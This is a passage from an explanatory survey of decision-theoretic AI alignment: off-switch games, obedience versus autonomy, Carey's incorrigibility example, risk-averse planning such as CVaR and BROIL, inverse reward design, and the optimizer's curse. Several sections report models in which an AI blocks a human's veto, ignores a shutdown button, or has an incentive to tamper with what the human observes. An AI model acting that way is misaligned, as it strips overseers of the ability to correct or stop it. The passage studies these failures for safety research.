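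Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can also arise while the robot is still uncertain, if it has another way to learn. Suppose the assistant could find out for certain how the owner feels by reading her old messages. If she makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, waiting for her is worth 8.32, while blocking her veto, reading the messages and then deciding is worth 9. The assistant is just as unsure as before, but it can now learn what she wants without waiting for her decision.

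An AI can reasonably defer less as it becomes more certain about people's values, if it has learned those values correctly. An assistant that has cleared a thousand folders of expired downloads should not need permission to clear the next one. But an assistant that assigns a probability of 0.001 to a folder containing keepsakes will be just as hard to stop if it reached that figure by misreading its user.

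### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures what people would give up by making a robot always follow orders. In each round of its model, a human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot's *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it can expect compared with following every order.

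The files example with an error rate of 0.2 illustrates this. The assistant follows the owner's answer when it is "junk", which happens 74 per cent of the time, so its obedience is 0.74. When the owner says "keepsakes", it archives the files instead. Its autonomy advantage is 7.44 − 6.88 = 0.56.

Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot, which acts on its posterior mean estimate of the human's preferences, never does worse in expectation than a robot that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns from more orders, its advantage over the obedient robot approaches the maximum possible, while the share of orders it obeys falls to the share that really are best. If the human makes more mistakes, the robot learns more slowly from her but eventually gains more from autonomy.

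These results assume that the robot's model is right. To see what happens when it isn't, Milli and colleagues simulated a human whose reward depended on ten features of each action, with ten actions to choose from. A robot whose model left out some of the features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but still reached the maximum advantage in the end. They conclude that designers should err toward giving the robot too many features.

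They also found advantages to a cruder estimate, the *maximum likelihood estimate*, which is the reward function that makes the human's orders most probable, with no prior. A robot that uses it will follow her first order as long as some reward function would make that order the best choice. A robot that uses the posterior mean or the MAP estimate may disobey that order because of its prior. The maximum likelihood robot also takes the same actions whatever value of β its designer assumes, which protects it from one of the mistakes described earlier.

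A robot can test whether its model of a person's preferences is missing features. For the first ten rounds, it obeys every order and records how often it would have rejected the order if it had estimated the person's preferences from that order alone. If it would have rejected more than a few, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when the model was complete.

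### When the model leaves out the truth

A person needs an off switch most when the AI's designers have made a mistake, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a mistake can remove the incentive to obey it. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

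The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are greater than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. In the 5 per cent of games where the code is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can't gain more than 2 in any game, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too.

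The robot still follows the expected-loss rule and is still uncertain about θ. But the human's order can only shift probability between two hypotheses, and the risky action is better under both. Since no order can change what the robot does, the robot assigns no value to her instructions.

Carey then tried several repairs:

- If the robot has a hard-coded rule to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then press the button if the robot disobeys. Her expected payoff rises to 0.9. If the robot can find a route that avoids the button, it is negative again.
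- If the designer adds a large reward for shutting down, the working robot shuts down too, and nobody gains anything.
- If the designer pays the robot exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down, the result depends on trifles. The robot accepts the button if avoiding it carries a tiny cost and avoids it if there is a tiny benefit.

Carey's numbers are invented, so they show that this failure is possible but not how common it is. They are consistent with Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. A defender could say that the designer should have included the correct sign among the hypotheses. If the faulty robot had given the correct sign a probability of just 10 per cent, an order to play safe would have raised the chance that the sign is correct and θ is 1 from 0.05 to above 0.9, and the robot would have obeyed.

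Carey answers that designers can't anticipate every mistake, and that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable. The burn-in test can miss such mistakes too. He imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one, gives both the same name and always performs the bad one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test and then does harm in every round. *Human Control* (2023) likewise notes that an inaccurate prior can stop people's instructions from correcting important errors.

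Carey therefore wants an AI to have a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, and to have no incentive to remove it. The hard-coded rule meets the first requirement. The second is harder to meet because an AI that gains anything by avoiding the module will try to avoid it.

### When the human sees only part of the situation

A person may know what she wants but not what the AI has found out. Garber and colleagues study this in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the AI are perfectly rational and want the same thing, but each sees only part of the situation.

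Their first example also concerns deleting files, but the uncertainty is about software. The human knows whether she has the old or new version of an operating system, and the AI knows which version its deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Human's system | Payoff from running old-version code | Payoff from running new-version code |
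|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human learns nothing about the code. Her best plan is then to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better if the AI waits only when it has the new-version code and runs the old-version code without asking, since the old-version code at worst fails harmlessly. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, the highest they can achieve. A rational AI that shares the human's goals therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch.

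Giving the human more information can make it best for the AI to act without asking more often. In a variant with three system versions, the human at first sees only whether hers is 1.x or 2.0. The best plan is then for the AI to always wait, which yields a utility of 1. Once she can tell 1.0 from 1.1, the best plan yields 4/3, but it requires the AI to run one kind of code without asking. Because the AI now waits only when it has the other kind, she knows which kind it has when it waits and can use her more precise knowledge of the system. If the AI still always waited, the best they could get would be 7/6.

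Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human and the AI more information never lowers the best expected payoff they can achieve, provided they coordinate perfectly. If the human ignores what the AI's decision to wait implies, giving her more information can lower the payoff. Letting the AI send a limited set of messages doesn't reliably make it defer more. In one constructed example, adding a single message to the set changes the AI from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

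If one player can tell the other everything, the conflict disappears. The AI could report which code it has and then always defer, which in the first example yields 2, more than either plan without communication. An AI that knows far more than it can explain may be unable to do this. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a more general setting, in which both players receive private information repeatedly and can affect what the other observes. According to Garber and colleagues, an AI in such games can have an incentive to tamper with what the human sees.

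### Reading an action as a signal

People also correct an AI through their actions, but the AI's model of them can leave them no way to do so. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns adding blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. One possible target shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human moves next, then the robot.

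A standard robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. She would then put her block at the side for certain if she wanted the first shape, and half the time if she wanted the second. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When b is 0.2, the result is only one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the second shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that she wants the second shape and completes it at the side. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants the first shape can't get it with any move. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because both moves are equally good ways to build the second shape.

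Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects the human to consider its reaction when she chooses her move. Someone who wants the second shape would start by placing a block on top, which is unambiguous, so a block at the side must mean that she wants the first shape. As the robot assumes she is more rational, its posterior approaches certainty, whatever its prior. They prove that this approach gives the best possible result in games where each goal has its own signal and sending that signal carries no penalty. The computation takes about as much work as planning with the goal already known.

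The signal can be faint, though. It relies on a thought experiment in which a simpler robot occasionally makes random moves. If b is below one third, then as those moves become rarer, the human has to be exponentially more precise for the signal to work. The evidence so far consists of proofs and calculated curves, with no human participants.

The method also depends on people signalling in this way. With b at 0.2, a fully rational human who signals her goal gets the right shape every time, compared with 80 per cent with the standard robot. If she builds as she would alone, the new robot misreads half of her attempts at the second shape and gets only 60 per cent right overall, while the standard robot still gets 80. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this kind of concern, and reply that their robot gives the human more control over the outcome even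 when its model of her is inaccurate. That is true for someone who learns how the robot interprets her moves, but a person who doesn't know the convention can give the wrong signal without meaning to.

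## Should the AI be more cautious than the average recommends?

If the disk is full and the owner is asleep, the assistant has to decide what to do without asking her. Under the expected-loss rule, it would delete her files despite a one-in-ten chance that she treasures them. Several groups of researchers have proposed rules that give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Such rules can prevent disasters, but they lower the average result and, according to a well-known argument, are irrational.

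### Rules that concentrate on bad outcomes

*Worst-case utility* is an action's lowest utility under any value hypothesis, and an assistant using this measure picks the action that scores highest on it. *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. *Value at risk* (VaR), a measure from finance, is the result that an action equals or beats with a chosen probability, here 90 per cent. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is an action's average result over a chosen worst fraction of the posterior, here 10 per cent.

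| Action | Expected utility | Worst-case utility | Largest regret | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 5 | −40 | 46 | 10 | −40 |
| Archive | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule, minimax regret and CVaR all favour archiving. The first two ignore the probabilities, so the assistant would still archive if the chance of keepsakes were one in a million. CVaR does use the probabilities, averaging over a chosen worst fraction of the posterior. If that fraction were half, deletion would score 0, and deletion would overtake archiving once the fraction passed about 83 per cent.

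VaR favours deletion because the keepsakes hypothesis falls entirely within the 10 per cent of cases that VaR leaves out. Deletion would score 10 however bad the loss was, but its score would drop to −40 if the probability of keepsakes rose to 0.11.

Under minimax regret, an assistant that may choose at random does better by deleting the files 8 per cent of the time than by always archiving them. Its expected regret is then 5.52 under either hypothesis, compared with a largest regret of 6 for always archiving. Following the rule amounts to assuming that the probability of keepsakes is 0.12, the value at which perfect information is worth the most. But if the files are keepsakes, the owner has an 8 per cent chance of losing her photographs, and she may not consider that cautious.

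VaR is more useful for checking a policy than for choosing one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. It samples reward functions from its posterior, computes the regret of its policy under each, sorts the results, and reads off a high percentile with a margin for sampling error. If the figure is too high, it asks for more demonstrations. An absolute worst-case bound would put all the weight on whichever feature the robot and the demonstrator differ on most, even if the demonstrations make that reward function very unlikely. (To make the regrets comparable, they fix the total size of the reward weights.)

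### A veto for plausible warnings

Another approach is to block an action if a credible hypothesis predicts harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee whose members hold rival theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote might overrule that member, but the highest risk estimate on the committee is always at least as high as the correct one.

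Since real hypotheses are not equally credible, they weight the alarm by the posterior. For a proposed action a, the AI finds the hypothesis

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\max_\theta\; p(\theta \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, \theta)$$

and rejects the action if the probability of harm under that hypothesis is above a threshold. Suppose harm means destroying something the owner wants. Deletion is certain to do this if the files are keepsakes and has a 1 per cent chance of doing it if they are junk. The products are 0.1 and 0.009, so the AI consults the keepsakes hypothesis and rejects deletion. Once the probability of keepsakes falls below about 1 per cent, the junk hypothesis has the larger product, and deletion passes if the threshold is above 1 per cent.

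The rule guarantees that the product for the selected hypothesis is at least as large as the product for the true one. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the true hypothesis almost surely becomes the most probable. Once it is, the selected hypothesis must predict at least as much harm as the true one. The proof requires independent observations from a fixed source and a prior that gives the true hypothesis some weight, and it does not show how much data is enough.

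It also requires that no two hypotheses predict the same data. This is a serious restriction for values, because two accounts of what someone wants can predict the same behaviour but disagree about harm, and more data will then never raise the probability of the true account relative to the false one. Suppose the false account starts with a probability of 0.7 and implies that an action has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, while the true account starts with 0.05 and implies that harm is certain. The AI will keep consulting the false account however much data it collects.

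*Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, a talk on the same research programme, describes a simpler veto, which blocks an action if its probability of harm, averaged over the posterior, exceeds a threshold. The average for deletion is about 11 per cent, so a 20 per cent threshold would allow it. The talk also gives an example of a robot facing two doors. Under one theory, the left door leads to people's deaths and the right to cake. Under the other, the left door leads to cake and the right to nothing. The robot should clearly go right, but minimising expected loss would also lead it there if deaths matter much more than cake. The example supports keeping both theories in mind but does not by itself justify extra caution.

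A veto needs no common unit of utility, because it depends only on whether an action causes harm. But it ignores benefits, and it can leave the assistant with no permitted option. This could happen if leaving the files alone were also harmful under one credible hypothesis, perhaps because they contained a virus.

### Balancing the average against the worst cases

A designer may want some protection against bad outcomes without ignoring everything else. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two in a method known as BROIL. It looks for the policy π that maximises

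$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[V^\pi(R)]$$

where V^π(R) is the policy's expected return under reward function R, and λ runs from 0 (only the tail counts) to 1 (only the average counts). In the files example, deletion scores 5λ − 40(1 − λ) and archiving scores 4. The assistant therefore deletes only if λ is above about 0.978. A weight of just 3 per cent on the worst cases is enough to save the files.

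To compute the policy, BROIL uses a form of CVaR that works for a finite set of sampled reward functions. If x_i is the policy's return under sample i, p_i is that sample's probability, and f is the worst fraction of interest, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \max_\sigma \Big[\sigma - \frac{1}{f}\sum_i p_i \max(0,\, \sigma - x_i)\Big]$$

For deletion with f = 0.2, the best σ is 10 and the result is 10 − 5 × 0.1 × 50 = −15. Averaging the worst 20 per cent directly also gives −15, since half of it is keepsakes at −40 and the other half is junk at 10.

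The return x_i is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, as in the averaging theorem for policies. BROIL makes those discounted visit counts the unknowns and adds a shortfall z_i for each sample. The problem becomes a *linear programme*, which standard software solves quickly:

$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\; \lambda\sum_i p_i x_i + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{f}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big) \quad \text{with } z_i \ge \sigma - x_i,\;\; z_i \ge 0$$

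Further constraints keep the visit counts u consistent with how the world works by requiring the visits to each state to equal its starting probability plus the discounted visits that flow in from other states. Dividing the count for each action by the total for its state gives the policy. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 squares in about two minutes on a laptop.

The first test concerns a factory that can replace a machine's parts or let the machine age through four stages. The average cost of neglect is low, but the cost is occasionally enormous, and this risk grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled cost functions and CVaR set to the worst 1 per cent, the policy for λ = 1 never replaces parts. The policy for λ = 0 sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages and always does so in the fourth. Intermediate policies give up a little expected return for a large improvement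 in the tail.

BROIL can also measure results against a demonstrator. This *baseline-regret* version replaces the return with V^π(R) − V^E(R), where E is the demonstrator's policy. In the second test, set in a small grid of red and white squares, one demonstration keeps to the white squares and heads for the exit, but gives no guidance for the top right corner, where the quickest way out crosses red. The policy for the average reward takes the short cut. The baseline-regret policy with a low λ avoids red entirely, because a penalty on red would lower its return but not that of the demonstrator, who never went there. The ordinary version with λ = 0 crosses one red square, since white squares may also carry a penalty and a long detour would visit many of them.

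BROIL scored better on both the average and the tail than two earlier methods, one risk-neutral and one based on a pure worst case. However, Brown and colleagues measured this across the posterior, without fixing a true reward function. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL optimises its own objective well, but not that people would prefer its behaviour.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous movement and did test it against known goals. In one task, a robot could cut through a grey region that was worth +40 or +50 with a combined probability of 0.7, nothing with probability 0.2, and −40 or −500 with a probability of 0.05 each. The region's average value is +5, but the worst tenth of outcomes averages −270. With λ near 1 the robot drove straight through the region, and with λ near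 0 it avoided the region almost entirely. Training became unstable at λ = 0, and the resulting policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail.

They then had robots learn from a few comparisons between demonstrations:

| Task and measure | Policy for the average reward | BROIL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Litter robot: pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Litter robot: steps in the forbidden area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
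| Robot arm: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm: steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the litter task, caution made the robot more useful. The average reward function gave about as much credit for standing on permitted ground as for picking up litter, so the robot gained little by collecting it. Many sampled reward functions penalized standing there, so a policy that had to score tolerably under those as well had to collect litter. The results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Javed and colleagues report the best λ they found for this task, and the difference in steps at the target is small compared with the variation between runs.

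### Treating a written reward as evidence

The robot whose designer had forgotten about lava used the worst-case rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method for interpreting the reward function she wrote, *inverse reward design*, assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment where she tests the robot. If w* is the list of true weights on features such as grass and dirt, and w̃ is the list she wrote, then

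$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*}\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where φ̃ counts how much of each feature the robot meets, on average, when it follows the written reward in the test environment. The product w*·φ̃ is the true reward for that behaviour, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards.

The test environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the true weight on lava does not affect the likelihood. The robot therefore learns about grass and dirt but not about lava. One approximation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use treats the designer as if she had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produced.

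"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the robot's map was 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise each terrain but had no reliable weight for lava. In another, two sensors always agreed on the designer's map, but on the new map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Two harder versions gave the robot only 50 raw measurements for each square. In one, the designer fitted a reward directly to the measurements, and in the other, the designer first trained a classifier to label the terrain.

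A robot that took the written reward literally often walked into the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case entered it much less often, even without being given a way to detect lava. Both robots did worst in the version with a classifier, because the classifier could label a lava square as the target before the robot could treat that label as uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the same robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" if its designer had not mentioned gold. Suppose a new object is worth +100 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01. A worst-case planner would avoid it. A planner that averaged over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes would score it at 89 and pick it up, so part of this problem comes from ignoring the probabilities. For the rest, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer.

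They also had to choose whether the robot should find the single reward function that is worst for a whole route or take the worst reward separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar terrains, which one hypothesis values at +5 and −5 and the other at −5 and +5. The route is worth 0 in total under both hypotheses, but the step-by-step method scores it at −10. That is more pessimistic than either hypothesis, yet the step-by-step method worked substantially better in their trials. They suspect sampling is the reason, because the whole-route method needs one sample that is bad for every dangerous terrain at once, while the step-by-step method needs only one bad sample for each.

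### The choice of zero

Adding a constant to every utility under one hypothesis changes neither the person's preferences nor the choice that minimises expected loss, but it can change the choice made by the worst-case rule. Suppose the designer adds 50 to every utility under the keepsakes hypothesis. Deleting the files is then worth 10 under both hypotheses, while archiving them is worth 54 under the keepsakes hypothesis and 4 under the other, and leaving them is worth 56 and 0. The worst cases are now 10, 4 and 0, so the assistant deletes the files. CVaR gives the same three scores and the same choice.

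The designer therefore has to pick a reference point, some result that counts as zero under every hypothesis. This choice can decide the outcome:

| Action that counts as zero | Worst case: delete | Worst case: archive | Worst case: leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | −6 | −10 | Delete |
| Archive | −44 | 0 | −4 | Archive |
| Leave | −46 | −2 | 0 | Leave |

Whichever action serves as the reference wins, unless another action is better under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared three reference points for Lavaland:

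- *The starting state.* A robot that is very unsure then tends to stay where it is.
- *The typical behaviour on the designer's map.* An unsure robot tries to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have crossed there.
- *All possible routes.* The robot subtracts a measure of how much reward is available in total under each hypothesis, so a route scores well if it compares well with the alternatives.

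Typical behaviour worked best as the baseline. The paper attributes this to the two maps being similar, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route around the lava, and expects the best baseline to vary with the situation. BROIL's baseline-regret version also uses the demonstrator as its baseline.

Regret avoids the problem because it compares each action with the best one available under the same hypothesis. Adding 50 to every keepsakes utility raises the utilities of the best action and the chosen action equally, so their difference stays the same. (Regret still depends on the unit used for utility under each hypothesis.) But which action is best depends on what else the assistant could do. Suppose it could also reinstall the operating system and wipe the disk, which would be worth 60 if the files are junk and −100 if they are keepsakes. The largest regrets become 50 for deleting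 the files, 56 for archiving them, 60 for leaving them and 106 for wiping the disk. The assistant now deletes the files, even though it has rejected the new option. Expected regret doesn't have this weakness, because a new option shifts it by the same amount for every action.

### The case against extra caution

The main objection to all these rules is that they count risk twice. It rests on three claims:

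1. The utilities under each hypothesis already include the person's attitude to risk.
2. The chance that the assistant has misread her is a risk like any other, so she should regard a 10 per cent chance of a misreading as she would a 10 per cent chance of a disk failure with the same result.
3. If she prefers one action to another, giving both the same extra chance of the same result should not change her preference. This is the *independence axiom*, one of the assumptions behind the theorem that represents preferences by expected utility.

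These claims and that theorem's other axioms rule out a further penalty on bad outcomes. A designer who thinks deletion is too dangerous should correct the utilities. If losing the keepsakes had a utility below −50, rather than its current −40, the expected-loss rule would recommend archiving.

CVaR violates the independence axiom, as the file example shows. Suppose the assistant realises that the owner may object to its having opened the folder at all, and gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.1. That leaves 0.81 for junk and 0.09 for keepsakes. Under the new hypothesis, all three actions have a utility of −100, because the assistant has already opened the folder. The final column gives equal weight to the average and the tail.

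| Hypotheses | Action | Expected utility | CVaR (worst 10%) | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two | Delete | 5 | −40 | −17.5 |
| Original two | Archive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| With the third | Delete | −5.5 | −100 | −52.75 |
| With the third | Archive | −6.4 | −100 | −53.2 |

The third hypothesis gives no reason to prefer one action to another. Yet it fills the worst 10 per cent by itself, so the tail no longer distinguishes the actions and the assistant deletes the files. Its caution about the keepsakes has vanished because it is worried about something else. (Measuring the tail in regret would avoid this particular failure, as every action has zero regret under the third hypothesis.)

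In the same example, the assistant would rather not know whether she minds about the folder, even if it could find out without any loss. If she minds, its choice makes no difference. If she doesn't, it is left with the original two hypotheses and will archive. Judged in advance, finding out therefore leads to the −53.2 in the table, and not finding out leads to −52.75. The assistant would accept a loss of up to 0.45 to avoid the answer. This can't happen under the expected-loss rule.

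The assistant could partly avoid this problem by choosing a complete policy in advance, as BROIL does, and sticking to it. Information can't lower the best policy's score, because a policy can ignore it. But the assistant would then have to delete the files after learning that she doesn't mind about the folder, even though applying the same rule again at that point would lead it to archive them.

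### Replies to the objection

The claim that the utilities already include her attitude to risk is doubtful in practice, because few systems learn utilities from choices between gambles. They usually infer them from ordinary behaviour with the exponential model of choice, and whether she dismisses a reminder is little evidence of how she feels about a small chance of losing her photographs.

A second reply is that the posterior may be wrong. CVaR, here the average over the worst 10 per cent, equals the lowest expected utility an action could have if the true probability of any hypothesis might be up to ten times its posterior probability. In the files example, this worst case raises the probability of keepsakes from 0.1 to 1. Mixing in the average makes the increase smaller, so an assistant with λ = 0.5 acts as if the probability were 0.55. At λ = 0.978, it acts as if the probability were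 0.12, the point at which archiving becomes as good as deleting. A designer can therefore set λ according to how far off the probabilities might be.

Bajgar and colleagues recently found evidence that caution helps most when the posterior is poor. On their 100 random grids, they derived two policies for each of three posteriors, one from the average reward and the other from the worst 10 per cent. The first posterior came from slow, accurate sampling, and they judged the others against it. The second came from their own faster approximation, and the third from the older, overconfident method they had compared it with. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best policy under the true reward.

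| Posterior and policy | Score on the true reward | Average over the reference posterior | Worst 10% of the reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate sampling, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Accurate sampling, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Fast approximation, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Fast approximation, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Overconfident method, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
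| Overconfident method, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the accurate posterior, caution made almost no difference to the true reward, and its gain in the tail was smaller than the standard error of either figure. With the fast approximation, caution lowered average return by 17 points and improved the tail by less than one point. With the overconfident posterior, caution turned a worse-than-random policy into a passable one, but it still scored far below the plain average policy from either of the better posteriors. A designer who can improve the posterior should therefore do that first.

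Caution of this kind can also fade as evidence accumulates. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to uncertainty about how the world behaves. The cautious estimate of a policy's value is below the true value on average, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Caution does not fade on questions the evidence doesn't address, so if the robot trains only in places without lava, it will stay as wary of lava as it was at the start, however long it trains.

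Some philosophers reject the independence axiom. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care about how spread out an action's possible results are, as well as how good each one is. On her theory, an action with two possible results is worth the worse one plus a fraction of the improvement, where the fraction r(p) depends on the probability p of the better one. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², deletion is worth −40 + 0.81 × 50 = 0.5, and the assistant archives. BROIL's objective is a special case, with r(0.9) = 0.9λ when it uses the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. The assistant deletes only if r(0.9) is above 0.88, so λ must again be above about 0.978.

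If the owner weighs risks in this way, an assistant that maximises expected utility for her ignores something she cares about. But r then describes her own attitude to risk, so the assistant has to learn it along with her utilities. A designer who picks one λ for all users skips that learning. The theory also doesn't remove the odd behaviour over free information, which comes from giving up the independence axiom.

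Finally, some harm is irreversible. If the assistant archives a folder, it can still delete it next month, but it can't undo a deletion. This is a strong reason to archive, and the expected-loss rule already accounts for it if the assistant's plan includes what it may learn later. That is why the rule favoured archiving first when the owner was certain to mention her wishes within a month. BROIL and the Lavaland planner plan as though they will learn nothing more about values, so their caution partly makes up for leaving out the option to wait and learn more.

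Planning for the worst case is a crude way to avoid irreversible harm, because it penalises uncertainty instead of irreversibility. Suppose an assistant is considering sorting its owner's folder by date. She might love or hate the change, but she could undo it with one click. A worst-case planner would refuse to try it, even though trying it is an easy way to find out what she likes.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with asking a person questions. The robot works through batches of environments, and after each batch the person answers questions about which of several reward functions leads to the best behaviour. Until the answers have narrowed the posterior, the robot plans using either the worst case or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance. In the files example, the variance of deletion is 225 and that of archiving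 is 0, so any multiple above about 0.0044 makes the assistant archive. But subtracting variance also penalises an action for the chance that it turns out better than expected, and Liampas acknowledges that the robot suffers from "blindness to success".

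## When does the expected-loss rule mislead?

Extra caution can partly make up for a bad posterior, but it does not correct it. When an AI minimises expected loss and the results are poor, the posterior may be wrong, the loss function may misstate what the person minds, the rule may be a bad way to combine them, or the AI may just have been unlucky. The posterior was wrong in both Choi and Kim's row of positions and Carey's flipped sign, as it is in most of the failures below.

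### Picking the best of many noisy estimates

An AI that scores many actions and takes the one with the highest score tends to pick an action whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens even when the scores are unbiased estimates. In their simplest example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average. This gap shrinks when the true values are further apart, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on the errors. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, fixed an error in their simulation and found that this pattern still held.

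Now suppose the assistant is comparing 100 ways to reorganise the disk. Their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent error of the same size. If x is an estimate, τ the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the errors, the posterior mean is

$$m = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,x$$

In this example, the posterior mean is half the estimate. The best of the 100 estimates averages about 3.5, and the action with that estimate has a true value of about 1.8 on average. An AI that uses the correct posterior predicts this value. An AI that wrongly assumes the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 multiplies the estimate by 0.8 instead and predicts about 2.8.

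| Number of actions | Best raw estimate | What that action delivers | Prediction if the AI takes the noise to be 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.67 |

A wider search finds better actions but makes an overconfident AI's predictions worse. The correct posterior mean needs no adjustment for the size of the search, because it is the expected value of every action given the AI's data, including the action the AI uses those data to choose. The optimizer's curse therefore comes from using raw estimates or a posterior that understates the noise, not from the expected-loss rule.

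In the table, the overconfident AI still picks the right action, because it shrinks every estimate by the same factor. Its mistake matters when it compares that action with an option outside the table. If asking the owner first is worth 2.2, the overconfident AI acts without asking, whereas an AI with the correct posterior would ask.

The choice can also go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one action has an estimate of 3 with a noise of 2, and another has an estimate of 1.5 with a noise of 0.5. Their posterior means are 0.6 and 1.2, so the second is better, but an AI that takes the estimates at face value picks the first. Unfamiliar actions usually have the noisiest estimates, so such an AI will lean towards the actions it understands least. (Training a language model hard against a learned reward model can go wrong in a similar way.)

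Smith and Winkler's remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which also estimates how much the true values vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author co-wrote an article that used the same approach, published a year after Smith and Winkler's. In the example, the 100 estimates have a variance of about 2. If the AI knows that errors account for 1 of this, it can infer that differences among the true values account for the remaining variance of about 1.

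But the method doesn't work if the AI is wrong about the noise. If it believes the errors have a variance of only 0.25, it will attribute the remaining 1.75 to real differences, multiply the best estimate by 0.875 and predict 3.1, which is further from the truth than before. The AI needs separate evidence about the noise, such as two independent estimates of the same action.

### Values that no hypothesis mentions

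Suppose the assistant's archive is a folder that the owner's colleagues can open, and none of the assistant's value hypotheses gives privacy any weight. The assistant will move her letters there without hesitation, because the average of those hypotheses gives privacy no weight either. More evidence won't correct this, since Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that includes privacy if it started at zero.

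In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied the possible effects of such an omission. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot maximises a proxy utility function that depends on only some of these attributes.

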